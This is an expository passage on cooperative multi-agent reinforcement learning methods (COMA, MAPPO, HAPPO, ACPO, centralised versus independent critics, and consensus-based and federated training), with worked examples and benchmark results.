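With V as the baseline, training encourages the worse action Y whenever the teammate happens to do well and discourages X whenever the teammate does badly. These errors cancel over many steps, since X averages +3 and Y averages −3 in both columns. COMA's baseline therefore removes noise that comes from the teammate and leaves the expected update unchanged. Foerster and colleagues prove in general that the baseline doesn't change the expected update. It doesn't depend on the agent's own action, and the action probabilities always add up to 1, so its contributions to the update average to zero.

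Difference rewards, an older approach, compare the team's reward with what it would have been if an agent had taken some default action. This usually means running the simulator again for every agent, and someone has to choose the default. COMA gets the comparison from its critic instead. The critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs one value for each action the agent could take, so a warehouse robot with six actions needs only six outputs, however large the team is.

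Foerster and colleagues tested the baseline in small StarCraft battles, with 35 training runs per method. COMA's average win rate was 4 to 10 percentage points higher on all four maps than that of a method with the same kind of critic but V as the baseline. On the hardest map, COMA won 47% of battles, while a simple hand-written rule won 63%. Amato describes COMA as very influential but not widely used today, because newer methods tend to outperform it.

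### Limiting the size of each update

MAPPO adapts a popular single-agent method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to teams. PPO reuses each batch of recorded steps for several updates but limits how far the policy can profitably move from the one that produced the batch. For each agent, MAPPO maximises

min( ρᵢA, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ), with ρᵢ = πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) / πᵢ,old(aᵢ | hᵢ)

The ratio ρᵢ measures how much more probable the recorded action has become, and the clip function keeps it between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. A is the joint advantage from the centralised critic.

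Suppose ε = 0.2 and an action had a probability of 0.4. If A is positive, the objective rises with the action's probability up to 0.48 and then stays flat, so this batch provides no incentive to raise it further. If A is negative, the objective rises as the probability falls to 0.32 and is flat below that. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient that corrects the move is not clipped.

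The critic learns to predict the returns that the team obtained, usually with a similar limit on how fast its estimates change. All agents use the same A, so MAPPO does not give each agent separate credit, as COMA does. Even so, *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) found that, with little tuning, PPO's final performance on four cooperative benchmarks was competitive with that of methods that learn from a large store of old data. Researchers had neglected PPO for teams, partly because they believed it needed too much data. Amato reports that some form of MAPPO is now the most widely used method with a centralised critic.

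### One network for several agents

Many implementations of these methods also share parameters between agents. In COMA, for example, all agents use the same actor network. Each agent gives the network its own observations and identification number, so the agents can still behave differently.

Sharing weights speeds up learning because every agent's experience trains them. If ten robots work in similar aisles, each step yields ten examples of how to fetch a box. The number of weights also stays the same as the team grows.

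Sharing one network can hurt performance when agents need different roles. Suppose ten robots with identical histories must split up, with five particular robots going left and the other five going right. A shared network without identification numbers gives every robot the same probability of going left. The best choice for that probability is one half, which makes the team split correctly once in 1,024 attempts on average. Separate networks could get it right every time.

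Identification numbers let agents that share a network take different roles, but Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents with different abilities and goals still interfere with each other's learning. An update that improves one role changes weights that another role depends on. The designer can limit sharing to similar agents, but must know in advance which agents are similar. Agents that share a network also need the same format for observations and actions. The designer can pad shorter formats with empty entries, though Zhong and colleagues consider this a poor general solution.

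### Updating the agents in turn

MAPPO updates all actors at once, computing each update as if the other actors kept their old policies. Zhong and colleagues show how this can fail with a small game that fits the two robots at the corridor. The team gets 0 if both wait, 2 if exactly one enters and −1 if both enter. If each robot waits with a probability above 0.6, entering is the better reply for both. If both then switch to always entering, they block each other and the team gets −1. If robot 1 switches first and robot 2 responds to its new policy, robot 2 waits and the team gets 2.

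Smaller steps reduce the danger, and PPO's clipping is meant to keep steps small. But MAPPO clips each agent's probability ratio separately. With ε = 0.2, ten agents that all stay within the clipping range can together make a joint action 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6 times as probable as before.

HATRPO and HAPPO, the methods that Zhong and colleagues present, update the agents one after another. The team first collects a batch of experience, and the training program fixes an order. The first agent updates its policy using the joint advantage A. Every later agent uses

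A · Π πⱼ,new(aⱼ | hⱼ) / πⱼ,old(aⱼ | hⱼ)

where the product covers the agents that have already had their turn. Suppose robot 1 has raised its probability of entering from 0.2 to 0.4. For robot 2's update, recorded steps in which robot 1 entered now count double, while those in which it waited count 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 times as much. Robot 2 thus learns from the old batch roughly as if robot 1 had followed its new policy all along. HAPPO limits each agent's update by clipping, and HATRPO uses an explicit bound on how far the policy may move.

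The method relies on the fact that the joint advantage equals the sum of what each agent adds, given the choices of the agents before it. If both robots choose at random, the corridor game is worth 0.75 on average. If robot 1 enters while robot 2 still chooses at random, the average falls to 0.5, so robot 1 contributes −0.25. If robot 2 then waits, the value rises to 2, so robot 2 contributes +1.5. These contributions add up to 1.25, the joint action's advantage over random play. Each agent can therefore look for an improvement given what the earlier agents have chosen, and the team's return improves as a result.

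This requires the agents to learn in an agreed order. Each agent must keep its policy fixed until its turn, and then needs to know how the earlier agents' probabilities have changed. The idealised procedure never lowers the team's return and converges to a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own part. The proof assumes that every agent sees the full state.

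Zhong and colleagues report that their methods generally beat the corresponding simultaneous ones on benchmarks with dissimilar agents, and that the gap grew as the agents became more different. They consider the extra computing time negligible, but Matsunaga and colleagues, whose own method is described next, disagree. They left HATRPO out of one StarCraft comparison because they estimated that training it would take up to 40 days.

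### Chaining the agents

A Nash equilibrium can be a poor result. In the shelf game, (B, B) is a Nash equilibrium because an agent that switches to A alone lowers the score from 0 to −12. *ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, a game in which two agents score 5, 10 or 20 if both choose A, B or C, and −20 if their choices differ. When each agent started with a 0.6 probability of choosing A, both simultaneous and sequential updates settled on A. If the remaining probability is split evenly between B and C, choosing A with such a partner averages −5 and choosing C averages −12, so neither agent has a reason to move towards C.

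In agent-chained policy optimisation (ACPO), agent 2's policy takes agent 1's action probabilities, φ₁, as an additional input. Each agent has its own critic, and with two agents the errors that drive learning are

δ₁ = γ′V₂(s, φ₁) − V₁(s)

δ₂ = r + γ′V₁(s′) − V₂(s, φ₁)

where γ′ is the square root of γ, so that one full round discounts by γ. Agent 1's error depends on V₂, which reflects how agent 2 responds to φ₁. A move towards C can now look good to agent 1, because agent 2 would also move to C. Matsunaga and colleagues prove that, with exact tables of values and full observability, this approach reaches the best joint policy from any starting point.

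The agents still act at the same time, so agent 2 doesn't observe agent 1's action. Instead, it uses a copy of agent 1's policy to calculate the probability of each action agent 1 could take. If the agents see different things, agent 2 uses a network that predicts these probabilities from agent 2's own history. The network is trained by comparing its predictions with the real probabilities. Each agent after the first is therefore deployed with a model of its teammates, which is accurate only as long as they keep the policies they had in training.

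In a simulated warehouse, the PPO version of ACPO beat MAPPO, HAPPO and HATRPO on every task, with the largest gaps for teams of 8 and 12 robots. It used the same settings as MAPPO, and its advantage almost disappeared when Matsunaga and colleagues removed the chained errors, so the chain seems to be responsible. The results were closer on a newer StarCraft benchmark, where QMIX had the higher average return in two of five scenarios. The number of network evaluations ACPO needs grows with the square of the number of agents, which could become a problem for very large teams.

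### Why the true state alone misleads the actors

The proofs for HATRPO, HAPPO and ACPO assume full observability. When agents have only partial views, it matters a lot whether the critic receives their histories or just the true state. The state is tempting because it is much smaller than the joint history. MADDPG and COMA helped make state-based critics popular.

Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate the problem with Dec-Tiger, a standard test problem. Two agents stand before two doors, one of which hides a tiger. At each step, an agent can listen or open a door. When both listen, the team pays 2 points and each agent hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Opening any door ends the episode:

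| What the agents do | Team reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the safe door | 20 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the safe door, the other listens | 9 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

Suppose both agents listen twice, and then each opens the door that its own two signals indicate is safe, or a random door if those signals conflict. Each agent opens the safe door with probability 0.85. The average reward from opening the doors is −12.175, mostly because the agents often choose different doors. The penalty for listening twice lowers the average total to −16.175.

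A state-only critic distinguishes only two states, tiger on the left and tiger on the right, so it can't represent how often the agents have listened or what they heard. In these episodes, the agents listen on two steps out of three, so the critic uses a 2/3 probability that they will listen next, whichever step they are on. Its value x for listening satisfies x = −2 + ⅔x + ⅓ × (−12.175), which gives x = −18.175.

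The critic keeps this value whatever the agents hear. Once both have heard the tiger on the left twice, there is a 99.9% probability that it is there, so listening again and then opening the right-hand door is worth 0.999 × 20 − 0.001 × 50 − 2 ≈ 17.9. (Lyu and colleagues give 19.93, which leaves out the penalty of 2 for listening again.) The state-only critic still values this plan at −18.175.

With a state-only critic, the δ used to train the actors includes the penalty for listening but not the value of what the agents learn from it. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so without discounting δ = −2 + V(s) − V(s) = −2, whatever the agents hear. With a critic based on the joint history, if both agents hear the tiger on the left at the first attempt, the estimate rises from −16.2 to about −1.0 and δ is about +13. If they hear it on different sides, the estimate falls to about −53.

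The error is only 2 points at the start of an episode, but that can still reverse a ranking. If both agents open the same door without listening, they average −15. Suppose they had a better policy that starts by listening and is worth −14. The state-only critic would value that first step at −16, lower than opening a door immediately. Amato expects agents trained with such a critic to open a door without listening.

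Lyu and colleagues prove that the bias also arises in other problems. Two joint histories can imply the same probabilities for the state but lead the agents to act differently afterwards. The histories then have different true values, but averaging the state values over those probabilities gives the same estimate for both.

A critic that takes both the histories and the state avoids the bias, because averaging over the possible states recovers the correct value:

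Q(**h**, **a**) = E[ Q(**h**, s, **a**) ], averaged over the states s that are possible given **h**

After both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, such a critic assigns listening again a value of 18 if the tiger is on the left and −52 if it is on the right. Weighted by the probabilities of the two positions, 99.9% and 0.1%, these values average 17.9, which is the correct value for that history. Individual updates are noisier than with a history-only critic, but they are right on average. As in QMIX, the state supplements the histories.

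State-only critics are often the easiest to train, and they work well when agents can see nearly everything that matters. Amato says this is true of the original StarCraft benchmark, and Lyu and colleagues think researchers often overlooked the bias because popular benchmarks lack real partial observability. Critics that take both the state and histories often perform best in practice. Amato notes that they can be easier to train than critics that take histories alone, although nobody yet knows exactly why.

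## Does centralised training beat independent training when one designer runs both?

In most published comparisons, teams perform about equally well with a centralised critic or with independent critics. The centralised critic does clearly better on some tasks and worse on a few others. The cleanest comparisons change only the critic, which receives either all the agents' histories or just its own agent's. Every actor still uses its own agent's history.

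### Why both critics give the same update on average

An independent critic for agent i estimates Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), the team's expected return given only what agent i has seen and done. (Unlike the utilities in value factorisation, this Qᵢ is a real estimate of the return.) Lyu and colleagues prove that it equals the centralised critic's value, averaged over everything the teammates may have seen and done:

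Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ Q(**h**, **a**) | hᵢ, aᵢ ]

The update to agent i's actor multiplies the critic's value by ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), which depends only on agent i's own history and action. An independent critic averages over the teammates' histories and actions before the update, while with a centralised critic the same averaging happens across many updates, so the expected gradient is the same.

Single updates do differ, as a small game from the same paper shows. Agent 1 picks cereal or pickles for breakfast, and agent 2 picks milk or vodka. The team scores 3 for cereal with milk, 1 for pickles with vodka and 0 otherwise. If both agents choose at random, an independent critic values cereal at 1.5 in every update, while a centralised critic values it at 3 when agent 2 picks milk and 0 when it picks vodka. Lyu and colleagues prove that the centralised critic's updates always have at least as much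 variance as the independent critic's. COMA's baseline, which compares an action with its alternatives, reduces this variance but doesn't remove it. With that baseline, the advantage of cereal is 1.5 with milk and −0.5 with vodka, while an independent critic with its own baseline gives 0.5 every time.

A centralised critic's estimates also become noisier when each agent sees only part of the state. Suppose two agents each see the result of a separate coin toss and must guess what the other saw. The team gets 10 if both are right, −10 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise. Neither agent can do better than chance, so an independent critic correctly estimates the expected reward as 0. A centralised critic's estimate is 10, −10 or 0 depending on the tosses and guesses, with a variance of 50.

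Because the expected gradients are equal, a centralised critic also can't move a team out of a poor equilibrium. In the climbing game, a standard test, two agents with three actions each score 11 if both choose the first action but −30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. With a teammate that acts at random, agent 1's first action averages −6.3 and its third 3.7. A centralised critic can represent the 11 exactly, but the actor's update averages it with the −30. In 50 runs per method, Lyu and colleagues' agents settled on a joint action worth 5 with either critic, while a central controller always found the 11. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in a 25-round version of the game. Independent PPO (IPPO), whose critic sees only one agent's information, and its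 centralised counterpart, MAPPO, both scored 175 out of a possible 275.

These proofs assume that the critics take histories as input and are already accurate for the current policies. Lyu and colleagues call the accuracy assumption unrealistic, because real critics learn while the policies change. An independent critic is harder to train because it must average over teammates' actions that it can't see, and that average shifts whenever the teammates learn. In the breakfast game, a centralised critic needs only a few samples, because a given joint action always earns the same reward. In practice, a centralised critic tends to have less error in its estimates but more noise in its updates, and the theory doesn't establish which matters more.

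In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, centralised and decentralised history-based critics usually performed identically, including on StarCraft, predator-prey and box-pushing tasks. The centralised critic did worse on a few tasks. In Dec-Tiger, the problem with two doors and a tiger, agents trained with a centralised critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door on the first step, while independently trained agents did better. In a task where agents must catch a moving target together, enlarging the grid from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12 reduced performance more with the centralised critic than with the decentralised one.

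### StarCraft and Hanabi

Much of the evidence comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit against the game's built-in opponent. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, reported that IPPO beat both QMIX and an early MAPPO on several of the hardest maps. A few months later, *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* compared IPPO with an improved MAPPO. The table shows median win rates on three hard maps, in percent:

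| Map | IPPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor (6 units against 24) | 80 | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| 6 units against 8 | 60 | 9 | 84 | 88 |
| 8 units against 9 | 90 | 80 | 83 | 84 |

The gap between the two versions of MAPPO on the corridor map is far larger than any gap between IPPO and MAPPO in the later study, and implementation details probably explain much of it. The later MAPPO gives the critic both global information and the agent's own observations. When the critic received only the benchmark's standard state description, which omits details such as the actions available to the agent, results on the harder maps were worse. Joining all the agents' observations into one input worked badly, particularly with many agents. The study also found that rescaling the critic's targets and reusing each batch of data fewer times improved results.

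In the later study, the win rates of IPPO and MAPPO were within 4 percentage points of each other on 22 of the 23 maps. The exception was a battle of 27 units against 30, where MAPPO won 94% of games and IPPO 70%.

Team size also mattered in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. MAPPO's critic also received the player's own cards. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.0 points out of 25 and MAPPO 23.9, but with five players, IPPO averaged 20.8 and MAPPO 23.0.

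IPPO's strong results were surprising because older independent methods had done poorly on StarCraft. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues traced them largely to clipping, the limit that PPO places on each policy update. Without clipping, their agents performed poorly on all six maps, and lowering the learning rate did not make up for it. They suggest that clipping makes the environment more stationary for each agent. IPPO still failed on a hunting task that penalises agents for attacking prey alone, so clipping does not remove the problem seen in the climbing game. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suspect that this problem does not arise in StarCraft because agents can coordinate in a series of easy steps instead of all at once.

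### Crowded warehouses

Papoudakis and colleagues compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks, tuning each algorithm separately for each environment. The benefit of a centralised critic was clearest in their simulated warehouse, where robots see a 3 × 3 patch of floor and earn a reward only when they deliver a requested shelf. The table compares IPPO with MAPPO, and IA2C with MAA2C, a simpler pair of actor-critic methods without clipping. It shows the best average returns over five training runs.

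| Warehouse | IPPO (independent) | MAPPO (centralised) | IA2C (independent) | MAA2C (centralised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, 2 robots | 20.2 | 21.2 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Tiny, 4 robots | 31.8 | 49.4 | 26.3 | 32.5 |
| Small, 4 robots | 19.8 | 27.0 | 6.5 | 10.3 |

The centralised critic helped with four robots, which often block each other in the narrow passages, but made almost no difference with two, which rarely get stuck. This fits a broader pattern in the study, where centralised critics were most useful when agents had to coordinate closely but could see little of each other. When agents could see everything, as in most of the tasks that involved collecting food on a grid, the critic's extra information was mostly redundant and returns were similar.

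Centralised training did not guarantee success, however. MADDPG, COMA, VDN and QMIX all use it, and none scored above 1.2 in any of the three warehouses. The comparison isn't quite even, because MADDPG, VDN and QMIX reuse old data and so got only a tenth as many training steps, but COMA got the full number and still failed. Papoudakis and colleagues suspect that the rewards are too rare for these methods to learn all they need to.

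### A case where independent critics failed

In *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues (2021) present MA-Trace, an actor-critic method that collects experience on many processors at once. Some of that experience comes from slightly outdated policies, so the method reweights it by how likely the current policies are to take the same actions. MA-Trace won at least 78% of games on 13 of 14 StarCraft maps with a centralised critic, but it learned much more slowly and failed to reach good performance when each agent had a separate critic.

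This result contrasts sharply with IPPO's success on the same benchmark. One possible reason is that IPPO's agents share one critic network, which learns from the whole team's experience, whereas each independent critic in MA-Trace has only one agent's experience to learn from. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, so this explanation is uncertain.

### How little the original StarCraft maps test

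StarCraft results are weaker evidence than their number suggests. *SMACv2* (2022) showed that policies given only the current time step, with no information about the battle, can win a substantial share of games on many of the original maps. The same units start in the same places every time, so a policy can win games by memorising a sequence of actions. The new version of the benchmark randomises unit types and starting positions.

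Other studies have had similar results. Zawalski and colleagues found that policies without memory could master every map except possibly one. On that map, their agents won almost every game early in training. But the benchmark rewards damage, and the enemies' shields grow back, so the agents learned to earn more reward by keeping the enemies alive and continuing to shoot them, and their median win rate fell to 0% by the end of training.

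If agents can win without memory, or even without observing their surroundings, the extra information in a centralised critic is unlikely to matter much. Near-equal scores on these maps are therefore weak evidence that the two kinds of training are equally good on harder problems. Rankings also may not carry over to other tasks. According to *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), many algorithms that did best on StarCraft and a football simulator can fall behind standard methods on other fully cooperative tasks.

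### How far both fall short of a central controller

Comparing two learning methods shows which does better, but not how far both fall short of an optimal central policy. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, measured this shortfall on simulated systems small enough for a planner to compute a nearly optimal central policy. Each system has four components that wear out. One agent per component decides when to inspect and repair it, and the team tries to keep the total long-run cost low.

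Bhustali and colleagues varied how many of the four components must work for the system to function. Decentralised teams were on average 0.3% worse than the central policy when all four had to work, and 10.3% worse when one was enough. This makes sense because an agent whose component is indispensable should repair it whatever the others do, but if any one component will do, the best choice depends on which ones the others are maintaining. The trend persisted when the researchers removed the fixed cost of starting a repair and when they varied the penalty for system failure.

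The averages cover both centralised and independent training, so they measure the performance lost when agents act without a central controller, not when they train without one. In the system that needed only one working component, the best decentralised method, which had a centralised critic, reduced the loss to 6.3%. All the decentralised methods also beat rules of thumb that the researchers had optimised for the task, so a comparison with those rules alone would not have revealed the loss.

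### What these comparisons leave unchanged

"Independent" usually describes only the critic's input. In Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' version of IPPO, all agents share one actor network and one critic network. In the later comparison with MAPPO, agents also share both networks wherever they are alike. Such sharing already counts as centralised training under Amato's broad definition.

Researchers also define centralised training differently. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) call training centralised when all agents share one network for their action values, and decentralised when each agent trains its own. If the same rule applied to actor-critic methods, IPPO with shared networks would be centralised, even though its critic sees only one agent's observations.

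Parameter sharing may account for part of IPPO's success. Papoudakis and colleagues ran nine algorithms with and without it. Average returns across the nine were higher with sharing in every environment except the simple matrix games, and the gains tended to be larger where rewards were rarer. The averages don't appear to differ significantly, but some individual results do. When Zawalski and colleagues gave each agent in MA-Trace its own actor network, the agents learned faster on some easy maps but failed completely on the hardest ones.

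Lyu and colleagues remove this confound by giving each agent in their independent method a separate actor and critic. But even in their experiments, one designer gives all agents the same reward and learning algorithm and trains them together in one simulator. The comparisons in this literature vary the critic's input but keep one designer in control of the learning. That control could be part of why independent training works so well. If clipping helps by keeping the environment steadier, each agent benefits from the limits on its teammates' updates, which exist because the designer chose the same algorithm for all of them.

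## What control over the agents does centralised training assume?

In every method described so far, centralised or independent, one designer decides how all the agents learn. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) write in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* that algorithms for cooperative multi-agent learning "assume full control over all M agents". By their definition, an algorithm controls an agent if it generates that agent's policy. They contrast full control with a warehouse that uses robots from companies A and B, where some boxes take three robots to lift. If company A runs the training, it controls its own robots, but company B's are uncontrolled agents because someone else sets their policies or their learning.

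The full-control assumption is that one designer sets every agent's objective, learning rule, training data and training schedule, and chooses which trained policies will interact. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) lists similar conditions, including a fixed number of agents, central access to information, synchronised updates, a shared reward and familiar partners. These conditions can fail separately, and different algorithms depend on different ones.

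### Reading and writing

A training program can have read access to an agent, which lets it obtain the agent's observations, actions or network weights, and write access, which lets it determine how the agent's policy changes. MAPPO has both, since its critic takes in every agent's history and its updates change every actor. MADDPG and HAPPO also read teammates' policies.

A centralised critic can use an agent's history even if the training algorithm has no control over how that agent learns. In *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents alongside teammates whose fixed policies the learning algorithm could not change. Some critics took in only the controlled agents' histories, while others also took in the teammates' histories. They prove that both kinds give unbiased advantage estimates if the critics are right on average. In their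 experiments, the critics with more information did as well or better. Company A could therefore train with a centralised critic without any say in how company B's robots learn, if company B shared those robots' records from joint practice sessions.

A designer can also control how agents learn while using very little of their data. In independent learning, each update uses only one agent's history, but the designer still chooses the update rule for every agent.

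### What fails when a part is missing

When all agents have the same reward, they also have the same value function. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, point out that single-agent methods can then treat the team as one decision-maker. VDN and QMIX use this shared reward in the target y and update all the agents' networks from a single error. The target also assumes that every agent will next take the action with its highest Qᵢ.

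Suppose the two warehouse robots' best next actions under VDN are worth 0.5 and 0.4. With no immediate reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the training target is 0.99 × (0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 0.89. If robot 2 pursues a different objective and takes an action worth only 0.1 to the team, the target should be about 0.59, so training overvalues the steps that lead to this point. MADDPG doesn't need a common objective because each agent has its own reward and critic, but the designer still sets every agent's updates.

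The learning rule matters because limiting one agent's update does not limit another's. Ten MAPPO agents that clip their updates at 20% can together make a joint action about 6 times as probable, but if one of them uses a different rule and triples the probability of its own action, the figure rises to about 15. HAPPO's idealised procedure is guaranteed never to lower the team's return, but only if every agent follows it.

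HAPPO also requires agents to update only in their turn. In the earlier example, robot 2 gave double weight to robot 1's recorded entries because robot 1's probability of entering had risen from 0.2 to 0.4. If robot 1 updates again out of turn and that probability reaches 0.6, the correct weight becomes 3, and robot 2 would be adapting to a policy that robot 1 no longer has.

Missing data can make a method unusable. VDN, for example, needs both robots' histories and actions from the same step. If company B withholds its robot's records, the program cannot compute Q₂(h₂, a₂), one of the terms in VDN's sum.

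The number of agents is often built into the networks. QMIX's mixing network has one input per agent, and a critic that concatenates all the agents' histories has a fixed position for each, so neither can accept another agent. Hu and colleagues describe CTDE methods as typically restricted to fixed sets of agents. This restriction is relatively easy to relax because some architectures, such as transformers, accept a varying number of inputs. Wang and colleagues built their method on IPPO partly because its critic does not depend on team size.

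After centralised training, a partner trained elsewhere can cause failures even if it has the same goal. With value factorisation, the agents' separate choices form the highest-ranked joint action only if every agent chooses by the function it learned in that training run. Actor-critic methods also depend on the training partners, because the policy gradient averages over what the current teammates do. Wang and colleagues instead treat the team's composition as part of the problem. A sampling procedure draws controlled and uncontrolled agents at the start of each episode, and the learning algorithm cannot influence this procedure, just as it cannot influence the transition function. Ordinary centralised training in effect assumes that the procedure always returns the team that trained together.

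### Why separate learners still need a common schedule

The best-known guarantee for decentralised training still depends on most of this control, even though the training itself seems not to. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2000) proves that if every agent follows its own policy gradient, together they make the same updates as a central program that follows the gradient for the whole team.

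The proof starts from the fact that each agent acts on its own history. The probability of a joint action is therefore a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

π(**a** | **h**) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) · … · πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

log π(**a** | **h**) = log π₁(a₁ | h₁) + … + log πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

Agent k's network weights ψₖ affect only its own term, so the other terms vanish when differentiated with respect to ψₖ:

∂ log π(**a** | **h**) / ∂ψₖ = ∂ log πₖ(aₖ | hₖ) / ∂ψₖ

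Leaving discounting aside, the central program changes ψₖ by αG times the left-hand side, where α is the learning rate and G the return that followed the action. Agent k can compute the right-hand side from its own history, and it knows G because the team shares the reward. The separate updates therefore add up to the joint one:

(Δψ₁, …, Δψₙ) = αG · ( ∇ log π₁(a₁ | h₁), …, ∇ log πₙ(aₙ | hₙ) )

If both procedures start from the same weights and use the same sequence of experience, they make identical changes at every step and converge to the same local optimum.

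That optimum may be a poor one. In an example that Peshkin and colleagues discuss, agent 1 can choose a safe 5 points for the team or a second round in which the team gets 10 if the agents' actions match and −10 if they differ. If agent 2 would act at random in the second round, agent 1 does best to take the 5, and agent 2 then has no reason to settle on one action. The central program can get stuck at the same optimum.

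Peshkin and colleagues note that the agents must learn simultaneously, and suggest that the arrival of rewards might synchronise them. Amato calls this concurrent learning, meaning that all agents run the same algorithm and update at the same time on the same data. He describes it as a hidden assumption of many decentralised methods.

The corridor game, in which the team scores 2 if exactly one robot enters, −1 if both do and 0 if neither does, shows what can go wrong without it. If robot 1 enters with probability p₁ and robot 2 with probability p₂, the expected score is

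J = 2p₁ + 2p₂ − 5p₁p₂

The slope is 2 − 5p₂ for robot 1 and 2 − 5p₁ for robot 2. Suppose p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.7, which gives a score of 1.1. The slopes are −1.5 and 1, so robot 1 should enter less often and robot 2 more often. If each robot changes its probability by 0.1 times its slope, the probabilities become 0.05 and 0.8, and the score rises to 1.5.

Now suppose robot 1 learns from old data, recorded when robot 2 entered only 10% of the time. It calculates a slope of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which has the wrong sign. Robot 1 moves to 0.35 while robot 2 moves to 0.8 as before, and the score falls to 0.9. Each robot has followed a valid gradient, but the gradients were calculated for different joint policies, so together they do not form the gradient of the team's return at either policy.

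A different learning rule can also lower the score, even with current data. Let p₁ = 0.35 and p₂ = 0.2, which gives a score of 0.75. If both robots follow their slopes as before, the score rises to about 0.84. Suppose instead that robot 2's rule is to switch at once to the best response to robot 1's current policy, which is always to enter. That switch alone would raise the score to 0.95, and robot 1's small step alone would raise it to 0.85, but the two changes together lower it to 0.65.

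This problem has arisen in practice in independent deep Q-learning, where each agent stores its past experience and trains on random samples from it. Although the agents collected that experience together, they sample different episodes, which makes learning noisy and unstable. According to Amato, early researchers got better results by turning the stores off. A later remedy was to index every store by episode and time step, and to give all agents the same store size and random seeds. The agents then train on the same moments without exchanging observations, but someone has to arrange the sizes and seeds beforehand.

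Agents can also take turns, with one learning while the others keep their policies fixed. This can lead to a Nash equilibrium, but the agents must agree on whose turn it is, so Amato counts such methods as centralised training.

Hu and colleagues rate independent learning as fully suited to agents that update on their own schedules. This is compatible with Amato's warning, because an independent learner can run on any schedule even though the convergence proof no longer applies if the schedules differ. Amato adds that such methods may still work well in some domains.

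### Private data under a common protocol

Networked and federated learning lie between central training and fully separate training, because the parties exchange learned parameters but keep some or all of their data to themselves.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, let each agent have a private reward. The common goal is to maximise the average of all the rewards. Every agent sees the full state and everyone's actions, and repeats four steps in one version of the method:

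1. It corrects its critic's weights using its own reward, which gives ω̃ᵢ.
2. It adjusts its policy using its critic.
3. It sends ω̃ᵢ to its neighbours in a communication network.
4. It replaces its critic's weights with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours', ωᵢ ← Σ c(i, j) ω̃ⱼ.

The averaging in step 4, called the consensus step, gradually spreads information about all the rewards among the critics. Each critic therefore learns to estimate the average return, even though no agent reveals its reward or its policy. Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for critics that are linear in their weights.

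The averaging weights c(i, j) determine how centralised the training is. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) points out that the agents learn independently if each gives all the weight to itself, and in effect share one central critic if all N agents get weight 1/N. Averaging only makes sense if all the critics have the same structure, so the parties must agree on a network design as well as a procedure.

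Step 4 also lets agents change their neighbours' critics. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta proved in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) that a single agent can make all the others optimise its objective just by learning from its own reward and skipping the consensus step. Zhang and colleagues had listed robustness to malicious attacks among the advantages of their approach.

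Suppose two agents start with a critic weight of 0, and a third always sends 1 and ignores what it receives. If the first two average all three values equally, their weights move to 0.33, then 0.56, then 0.70, and keep approaching 1. Their own rewards pull the weights back, but in the proof the learning steps shrink over time while the averaging does not, so the pull fades. In the end all the agents maximise the third agent's objective. The proof doesn't depend on bad intent, so a robot whose radio can send but no longer receive would have the same effect.

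*Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021) proposes two algorithms that let the other agents keep improving even if one agent sends arbitrary messages and follows an arbitrary policy. Not every agent has to comply, but the cooperative agents must still share a protocol.

In federated reinforcement learning, a central server usually averages the participants' model parameters. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which each participant trains on its own data for a while, then sends its parameters to the server, which sends back the average for the next round. The server changes every participant's model without seeing the data it was trained on. The participants may also work in different environments, and then they share what they learn without having to coordinate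 their actions.

The table compares what the standard forms of these methods require.

| Method family | Objective | Learning rule and timing | What agents or the trainer must read | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value factorisation (VDN, QMIX) | One shared reward | One update corrects all agents | All histories and actions; for QMIX also the state | Fixed in QMIX |
| Centralised critic (MADDPG, COMA, MAPPO) | One shared reward; MADDPG also allows separate ones | Designer sets every agent's update | All histories or observations; for MADDPG and COMA also all actions | Usually fixed by the critic's input |
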